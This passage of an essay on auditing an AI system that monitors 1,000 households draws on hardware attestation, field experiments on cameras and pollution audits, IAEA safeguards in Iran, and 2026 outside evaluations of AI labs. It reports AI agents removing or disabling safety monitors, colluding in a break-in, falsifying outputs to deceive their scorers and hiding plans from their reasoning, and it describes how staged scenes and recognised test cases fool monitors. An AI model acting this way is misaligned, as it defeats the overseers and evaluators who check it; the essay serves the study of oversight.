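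The computer that runs the evaluator can use the same methods to attest to which version of the evaluator it is running and to sign each score together with the hashes of the pictures used to produce it. If somebody had changed the evaluator's parameters since April, the municipality would see a different version in May.

### What a valid signature proves

If the key is still secret and the chip works as designed, these checks prove that this device produced these bits, in this order, while running this software. That would settle the dispute over the woman's record if somebody had altered it after the device signed it.

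Trusted hardware does little against staging or selective recording, though it can make gaps in the record easier to notice. If someone other than the owner wears a step-tracking device, that person's footsteps pass every check. A camera aimed at the one full shelf in an otherwise bare kitchen still produces valid signatures. If cameras work in only 920 of 1,000 households, their footage is also validly signed, even though the other 80 households are missing from the record.

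An attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't show that the software works properly. If the assessors approve an update that drops "don't know" answers from a survey, the attestation will correctly confirm that the faulty version is running. Attestation might still have helped when one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor while copying a program, because the changed program would have had a different hash, and an outside reader that accepted only approved versions could have rejected it. But every legitimate update also changes the hash, so the protection depends on people examining updates before they approve them.

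#### False physical inputs

People can also mislead a sensor without opening it or arranging a scene. Some sensors produce an electrical signal in response to things they weren't designed to measure. Researchers have used sound to influence motion sensors, and electromagnetic waves to make a thermometer's software display a temperature far below absolute zero. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the signal is already false when the chip signs the reading.

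A program can reject an impossible sensor reading, such as a temperature below absolute zero, but may accept a plausible false one, such as 20°C in a cold bedroom. One defence is to compare sensors that work on different physical principles, since interference that affects one may not affect the other. For example, a pressure sensor in a mattress could be used to check a wearable that measures movement. Another defence is to have sensors report diagnostic information that they don't usually output, such as signs of vibration at a frequency known to disturb them.

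Automatic checks can also discard accurate readings. A US government weather and climate agency found that its software had wrongly excluded data from a temperature sensor in Alaska because the readings looked anomalous. Similar software might discard readings that show no movement for two days from a woman who normally walks every morning. The municipality should have someone investigate such readings before any program removes them.

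#### Keys, chips and repairs

Whoever has a device's private key can sign false records that pass every check. It is safest for the chip to generate its own key, so that neither the manufacturer nor the installer has a copy. Each device should also have a different key. If all the cameras shared one, anyone who extracted it from a single camera could forge records from all 1,000 homes.

The list of public keys needs as much protection as the private keys. The records office uses it to look up which key belongs to the kitchen of household 212, and somebody has to update it whenever a camera is replaced. A party that can edit the list can register its own device under the household's name without stealing a key. Neither the household system nor the firm that repairs the cameras should be able to edit it.

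The records office's checks cannot detect a chip that was compromised during manufacture. The office accepts an attestation because the manufacturer vouches for the chip, so a manufacturer that built in a second way to use the key could defeat the whole scheme. Buying from ordinary stock makes it harder for a supplier to prepare special devices for this customer. The municipality could also have a laboratory take some of the chips apart, but this would not show that the others are sound.

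Even a correctly made chip can be defeated by someone with physical access to it. In 2025, researchers with such access broke the protections of commercial secure processors of the kind companies use to attest to software in data centres. Manufacturers have generally treated physical attacks as outside the scope of these products. That position is easier to accept for a guarded data centre than for a kitchen, where carers and repair staff working for the household system may be alone with the device. The reliability of an attestation from a home therefore depends on how well the chip is physically protected.

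The usual physical protection is a seal, which shows whether someone has opened the case but does not keep anybody out. Opening the case damages the seal in a way that is hard to repair or copy. Maintenance weakens this evidence because technicians have to break seals to make repairs. If each home needs one repair a year, the municipality will have 1,000 seals broken for legitimate reasons and could easily miss one broken by tampering. It would be better for technicians to replace whole units without opening them. The records office could then keep a list of seal numbers and inspect every returned unit.

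### Cameras in Indian schools

Much simpler hardware has worked well when people had a reason and an opportunity to falsify its records. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) describes a randomised experiment in village schools in India, where teachers were often absent. Seva Mandir, the charity that ran the schools, gave cameras to 57 of them, and a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. Another 56 schools were the comparison group.

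The cameras stamped each picture with the date and time. Heavy tape covered the buttons that set the clock, and a seal would have shown any tampering. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month if they attended for fewer than ten days, and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in the comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees.

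Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the schools with cameras and 42% of the time in the others. Before the programme, the absence rate was 44%. A separate research team measured these rates through unannounced monthly visits and did not share its findings with the charity, so the evidence for the cameras' effect did not come only from the cameras. Nobody tampered with a camera's clock, although one teacher used a camera for another purpose.

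Duflo and colleagues also used the visits to check the photographs. The two kinds of evidence agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days that had both. On 13%, the visitor found the school open but the photographs did not qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. On the remaining 7% (88 days), the photographs qualified but the visitor found the school closed. On 54 of those days, the teacher was present for both photographs but away in the middle of the day. No seal could have revealed these absences, because the photographs were genuine.

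The experiment cannot show what effect the cameras would have had without the pay rule, because no school had one without the other. Duflo and colleagues think the money mattered most. Near the end of a month, teachers who had already missed too many days to earn any bonus had no financial reason to come in. They became more likely to attend when a new month began, while teachers who had been earning the bonus showed no such jump. A statistical model built on this pattern could explain the whole difference between the schools by pay alone. On this reading, the sealed cameras were useful because they gave the charity a record it could safely base pay on.

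Visitors found that teachers who were present in the camera schools were just as likely to be teaching as those in the other schools, so paying for attendance didn't fill classrooms with idle teachers. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. After four years, teacher attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72% against 61%, though the gap had narrowed.

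For the municipality, the result is encouraging about ordinary staff but provides little evidence about a capable AI system. The teachers had modest sums at stake, no special technical skill and a reputation to protect in a small village. The municipality would also need to change the rule that gave teachers credit for a missing day if they called a hotline to report a broken camera, because it would reward a household system for broken sensors.

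### Air monitors in China

Chinese cities offer a test on a much larger scale. Local officials had reported their own air pollution, and the national government judged them partly on the results, but it then introduced monitors that sent in readings automatically. Cities switched on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used this in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* to compare reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, just before and just after each switch. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

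Switching to an automatic monitor does not make the air dirtier, so if a city had been reporting 100 units and its new monitor showed 135, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Differences between the old and new instruments could explain part of the jump. But Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. Instrument differences alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although poorer cities may also have had worse equipment.

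Once the automatic monitors were running, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false reports had led many to think the air was cleaner than it was and buy too little protection. Similarly, a family that reads a reassuring score for household 212 may put off a visit.

Automation protected air-quality readings after the instrument had taken them, so anyone who wanted a better figure had to interfere before the measurement. In Xi'an, officials obstructed the air reaching intact monitoring instruments, which then correctly measured air that was cleaner than what residents were breathing. A court convicted the officials in 2017. Signing the readings would not have exposed the tampering, because every signature would have been valid.

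Pressure can also shift to the people who run the instruments. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a set of conference slides on later research into Chinese pollution control, describes collusive ties that formed after a reform, with procurement followed by underreporting. The automatic network had about 1,500 stations in 367 cities by then, so good instruments alone did not remove the problem. A municipality should want to know whether the contractor that operates its sensors also sells anything to the developer of the household system.

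### Instruments on a host's territory

Arms control has the longest experience of running instruments on the premises of the party under suspicion. The country that receives the instruments is the host, and the party that wants the readings is the monitor. The monitor worries that the host will forge the readings, while the host worries that the instrument will send out secrets unrelated to the treaty and so wants to read everything that leaves. Encrypting the data would satisfy the monitor but alarm the host, which could no longer read what the instrument sends.

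Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States spent nearly two decades on this problem. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents a solution that authenticates the readings without keeping any part of them secret from anyone. It combines two or more private authentication channels, so each party has to trust only the part of the system it contributed. Forging a reading undetected would require all the parties to collude, and outsiders can check who is right in a dispute.

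In household 212, the camera could contain three signing chips, one each from the records office, the municipality and the developer of the household system. A picture would be accepted only if it had all three signatures. No party could then forge a picture alone, whether the developer wanted to show a full kitchen or the municipality wanted to show an empty one as an excuse to cancel the contract. If the developer published its own key and then claimed that anyone might have faked the pictures, the other two signatures would still authenticate them. Residents could read everything the camera sent, since the signatures don't depend on keeping the pictures secret.

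Simmons assumes that a suitable instrument already exists and that manipulating its data is the only way to deceive. The scheme would therefore not detect a picture of the full shelf, which could carry three valid signatures as easily as one. It also cannot make a host hand over the data, which has been the greater difficulty in practice.

#### Seals and shared equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, combines seals with cameras. Inspectors count the material in a container and seal it. If the seal is intact on their next visit, they do not need to count again. Cameras watch areas where a seal would interfere with ongoing work. Together, the seals and cameras provide what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them rely on what they last verified.

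The municipality could use the same method for medicine. A pharmacist counts 90 tablets into household 212's dispenser and seals it. The dispenser logs each tablet it releases, but not who swallows it. After 30 days at one tablet a day, with the seal intact, there should be 60 left. If a week is missing from the log, somebody has to count the remaining tablets to find out how many the dispenser released.

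The IAEA also shares some equipment with other inspectorates, such as the European Union's. Sharing saves money and spares nuclear plant operators a second set of cameras. Each inspectorate must still be able to reach its own conclusion, so each needs its own way to verify that the shared camera and its data are genuine. A records office and a municipality that share sensors would also each need their own way to verify them.

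#### Iran's cameras from 2021

Iran accepted additional monitoring under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. According to IAEA (2025), Iran then gave up its commitments step by step and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021.

Cameras remained at several sites, but Iran kept the recordings. Daily Times' *UN nuclear chief casts doubt on missing Iran data* reported that Iran said it would give the IAEA the footage only once the United States lifted its sanctions. Some surveillance data was missing altogether from a workshop at Karaj that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said his experts would try to fill the gap with analysis and modelling, using their knowledge of the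 equipment there. Such a reconstruction can test whether Iran's account is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the recordings.

Iran later moved the Karaj equipment to Natanz. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, reports that the IAEA found the machines there still under its seals and concluded that they were not operating. Iran had also set up production at a site in Esfahan. The seals on the Karaj equipment did not cover that site, and without the recordings from its cameras, the agency could not confirm whether production there had started.

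In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the JCPOA. Crisis Group records the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation arguing that Iran had accepted the cameras to end accusations against it, and that they had no further purpose if the accusations continued. This is a fair complaint about the bargain, since the sanctions relief Iran expected had not lasted, but the IAEA says it still lost continuity of knowledge because of the removal.

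A household system could likewise leave every camera untouched but withhold the footage. Cameras in the 1,000 homes should therefore send their records to the records office within minutes, so that the system never has a large store to withhold. Unlike the IAEA, the municipality can also dismiss the system, but only if somebody else is ready to run the 1,000 households.

#### The position in late 2026

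War has since stopped most of the remaining monitoring. Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September, then declared the agreement void in November. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026.

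The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the first attacks. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it. It can no longer state the size or location of Iran's stockpile. It also cannot give a current number of centrifuges, because it has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021.

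In September 2026, inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant but visited no other site, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month, the UN nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November, the agency repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and proposed that inspectors return step by step.

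Iran has not accepted. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

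Najafi is right about part of the loss. Inspectors left in June 2025 because of the attacks, and no seal or camera can be expected to survive a bombing. But the gap in the agency's knowledge of centrifuges began more than four years earlier. The agency also lists 13 declared facilities that the attacks did not affect. Three are at Bushehr, and the agency reported in June 2026 that it had been unable to visit the other ten.

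The IAEA has fallen back on evidence that Iran cannot withhold. Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA asked to inspect the material inside, because the images could not show what was still there.

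## Independent auditors and the access they are given

An auditor of a wellbeing monitor needs to be free to decide what to ask about. The IAEA had this freedom, since it could decide which tunnel to ask about even though its inspectors could not get in. In the arrangement for the 1,000 households, each organisation sees mainly its own part of the monitoring chain. An auditor takes no part in producing the scores and checks whether the whole chain gives true results.

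### What an auditor adds

The auditor chooses what to examine. Suppose somebody has falsified the records of 40 of the 1,000 households, and a careful look at any of those records would expose it. If the auditor picks 50 households at random, she has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 40. With 100 households, the chance is 99%. If the household system picks the households for her, the chance may be zero. She might also sample more heavily from households with very good scores, since the nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls.

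She can also test the monitor with planted cases whose true answers only she knows. For example, she could rent five flats, hire actors to live in them and enrol the actors as ordinary households. In each flat she would arrange something the monitor should report, such as cupboards that stay bare for three days. The honest monitor described earlier wrongly reports "well" for 5% of households that live badly, and the forged one for 90.5%. If she fails any monitor that gets three or more of the five flats wrong, she will fail the honest monitor about 0.1% of the time and the forged one 99% of the time.

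This works only if the party forging the reports can't recognise the flats. If it recognises each flat with 80% probability and reports honestly on those it recognises, the chance of a wrong report from any one flat falls to 22%, and the test exposes the forging only about 8% of the time. Planted households therefore need ordinary names, medical histories and delivery records, and the auditor should replace them once anyone has learned which they are.

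Organisations that test AI models have a similar problem with leaked questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons keeps reserve sets of questions for its AILuminate safety benchmark so that it can rotate them. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a form of testing in which Google cannot see the evaluator's questions.

The point where a planted case enters the chain determines which links it tests. A false recording inserted into storage tests only the evaluator and the report, while a flat with bare cupboards tests every link from the scene onwards. The auditor also needs some flats where people live well, because a monitor that raised the alarm everywhere would catch every bad case. She can't stage every kind of case, since she can't withhold medicine from a real patient, and an actor can fake bare cupboards more convincingly than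 a year of loneliness.

A company can also test its own monitor with planted cases. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to disable them. These tests are useful engineering, but the company both designs them and decides what counts as passing. A post from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, raises doubts about planted cases more generally. One way to show that a test would catch a misaligned model is to plant misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. The post argues that current exercises of this kind don't strongly support that conclusion. Somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, and the faults that worry an auditor most may be ones nobody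 has thought of.

The auditor can also compare the monitor's output with records that someone else keeps for another purpose, like the hospital claims that exposed unreported falls. If the kitchen camera in household 212 shows someone cooking on three days when the water meter recorded no use, either the camera or the meter is wrong.

Finally, she can publish what she finds. The municipality chose the household system and pays for it, so its officials may be reluctant to announce that it is failing. If the auditor publishes how many test flats the monitor got wrong, residents' families can read it too. She has to leave out names and recordings, as well as any details of the flats that would help the system recognise next year's test flats. But anyone who wants to hide a bad result can give the same reasons for removing it, so her contract should settle in advance who decides what to remove.

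### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An auditor with all these methods may still report what her client wants to hear. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year.

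The system's safeguards limited a team to 15 audits a year and an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who cheated. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

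The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
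- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. The repeat readings ruled out an innocent explanation for the cluster just below the limit, that plants were saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply.

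Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still misreported under the new system, since 39% of their boiler readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. The improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one.

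About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

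The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had a record of violations and were far above average on other pollutants.

#### Which part worked

The experiment tested the four parts as a package because the sample was too small to test them separately, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence about two of them.

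Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the money made auditors more truthful, but anything else that changed for those auditors at the same time could also explain the jump. The evidence about repeat measurements is more tentative. When the colleges began rechecking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate under that system.

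The data do not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central pool. The researchers argue that each part would be weak without the others. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors paid a flat fee from a pool still want a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can pay the auditor privately for a good report. At the old price, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements.

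The municipality could adopt all the measures used in Gujarat. Each year, the records office could choose an auditor at random and pay her a fixed fee from a fund supported by several towns and the developers of their household systems. If she examined 200 households, a second auditor could re-examine 40 of them, and the first auditor's bonus could depend on how closely their findings agreed. This would cost more than letting the developer hire the auditor, just as honest audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice the old price.

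The Gujarat results might not carry over to a household system, for two reasons. First, the regulator in Gujarat had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants knew a truthful report could lead to a shutoff. A household system whose municipality never acts on bad findings would have no such reason to improve. Second, a system that arranges every delivery to a home could stage good behavior for an audit far more easily than a plant could. Staging was possible even in Gujarat, where auditors under both auditing systems agreed the dates of their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters just for the day.

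### Minimum terms for embedded evaluators

AI companies in 2026 mostly choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The newest kind of auditor is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

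AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out five conditions that would make such work credible:

- Evaluators are independent of the company. They keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- The company admits several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree.
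- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may remove only specific kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit, and evaluators can speak to its board without a filter.
- The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive them.
- Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Customers' data is an exception.

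More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for evaluation organisations that stand to gain from more embedded work, but they signed in a personal capacity, and the conditions would also apply to their employers.

A company could meet all five of the letter's conditions while choosing and paying its own evaluators, which the Gujarat reform did not allow. The letter forbids payment only when it depends on the findings. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for AI companies than for textile plants, because few organisations have the skill to examine the largest AI models. A body that the companies do not control could still choose evaluators from a short list.

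### What Anthropic has done

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced an agreement with the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, including being able to follow a model through training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, but also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Gujarat experiment supports such funding only as part of a larger package of changes.

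A second arrangement followed in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR's team has started to receive employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others. These terms come closer to the letter's conditions than a paid contract does, although Anthropic still selects the evaluators.

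### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which AI companies accept independent assessment. The table also draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes the terms at length.

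| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly its monitors later | Models saved at stages of that run, its training and test records, and its monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
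| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; selected models, tests and researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

Apollo organises its work around claims that evidence could refute. It will assess whether training gave models no incentive for subversion, whether strong tests fail to provoke it, whether models have never attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the household system, the claims would be that its training never rewarded forged reports, that it does not forge one when tempted in a test flat, that it has forged none in service, and that somebody would notice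 if it planned to. Separate claims let readers see which ones the evidence supports, so a general verdict of "safe" does not hide a failure in one of them. OpenAI has also argued that useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was meant to examine. The claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable may be the hardest to establish, because models have learned to leave their plans out of their written reasoning.

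To check the first claim, auditors need access to training records as well as finished models. Apollo Research has argued that testing the final version of a model is not enough to assess whether it is scheming, and that outsiders should also examine earlier versions, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

#### Redaction and conversations with staff

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

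That last right is useful. Suppose a nurse tells the household auditor that staff silence alarms at night. If the developer refuses to confirm this, the auditor can still report that she asked about alarms and got no confirmation. But the auditor may never hear about the alarms if the nurse has to go through the developer first. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with employees outside an approved list who contact it. A nurse under this rule would reasonably keep quiet, even if the developer had never refused a request.

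#### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the METR assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

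Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices (thezvi). The omission is serious because California sued OpenAI that week over what the state described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control (ITPro).

Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in in July. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary. All three had seen the arrangements from inside, though people who have lost their jobs may judge a former employer harshly. According to Mowshowitz, they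 were apparently fired for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to the most important safety claims.

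The reply is reasonable as a defence of a first phase. Auditors may learn more from six weeks on one set of tests than from six months of unstructured time in an office, and a company has good reason to guard unreleased models. But the reply doesn't rebut the charge that Altman promised something else. Someone who can see only the records for an agreed task and needs approval to talk to most colleagues does not have an employee's access in any ordinary sense. The November terms also conflict with the Forum's letter over private conversations with staff and, in Transluce's case, over publishing findings.

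Access can also end too soon. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The household auditor would be in the same position if she found a fault in April's software and the developer released May's before she could check the repair.

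### Reading through the audited company's AI

Even an auditor with good access may depend on the audited company to understand what she sees. The most detailed example is the outside investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood carried out the investigation, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and worked at OpenAI for six days in total.

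The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the program that scored them. At least 7% of the agents' records contained commands or outputs the agents had falsified, though all the examples they saw were small tests.

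OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the questions covered. The later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from removals the report mentions.

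METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this incentive, which resembles the one in Gujarat, where auditors needed a reputation that would bring in the next client.

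#### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

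A household auditor could do the same with a grocer's receipts. If she picks 100 deliveries at random from the grocer's own books and 15 don't appear in the monitor's records, the monitor is missing deliveries more than occasionally. The method works only if no single party has edited both sets of records. METR had to consider that this condition might not hold, because agents later gained enough control over the message system to alter it, and the investigators could not entirely rule out that they had.

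#### When the analyst is also a suspect

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR considered the analysis agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Together the analysis agents wrote over a thousand pages, which were hard to check.

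Some of the analysts' errors were systematic. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

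The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they weren't confident they would have detected any. A model that had cooperated with other agents in the attack might have tended to protect them in the analysis. OpenAI also had to switch off filters that blocked questions about hacking, and it raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. METR says a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

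The auditor of 1,000 households would face the same choice. One camera in each home would produce 720,000 hours of footage in a 30-day month, so she would need an AI to watch most of it. If she used the model that runs the household system, it might describe a room of sedated residents as peaceful for the same reason the system left them sedated.

She can still decide which questions to ask and which homes to look at, and she can check a random sample of the evidence herself. Suppose she compares 60 of 1,300 summaries with the original recordings and finds no mistakes. If 5% or more of the summaries were wrong, she would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one, so her result is good evidence that careless mistakes are uncommon. But if the model has deliberately misdescribed a single recording, the chance that her sample includes it is only about 5%.

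She can narrow that gap by slipping recordings whose content she knows into the material the AI reads, including some in which the household system plainly deceives somebody, and checking whether the summaries mention the deception. She can also give the same recordings to another developer's model and watch the ones on which the two models disagree, though both may miss the same things. If she lacks the resources for either check, she would do better to examine 50 homes closely and publish that number than to claim to have audited all 1,000.

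## Physical inspection and direct contact with the people monitored

An auditor who wants to examine 50 homes closely has to visit them. The kitchen camera in household 212 covers one full shelf, and the household system can detect exactly what is in view. During a visit, the auditor can open any cupboard, put her own thermometer in the bedroom, count the tablets in the dispenser and ask the woman with the heart condition, in private, how she spent the week. The auditor also chooses which home to visit and on which day.

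Visits raise the cost of falsifying a good report, $c_F$ in the earlier inequality, towards $c_R$, the cost of earning one. The system can mislead the camera by keeping one shelf full, but to mislead a visitor who may open any of twelve cupboards, it has to fill all twelve, which means supplying the household with food. Visits work best for things that stay after the visitor leaves, such as food, and less well for things the system can withdraw an hour later, such as heating.

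### How many homes to visit

Suppose somebody has falsified the records of $d$ households out of $N$, and an inspector visits $n$ homes at random. Assume for now that a visit always exposes a falsified record. The first falsified household is among the unvisited homes with probability $(N-n)/N$, the next with probability $(N-n-1)/(N-1)$, and so on, so the chance that she misses all of them is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \prod_{i=0}^{d-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{N-i}\right) \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N-\frac{d-1}{2}}\right)^{d}.$$

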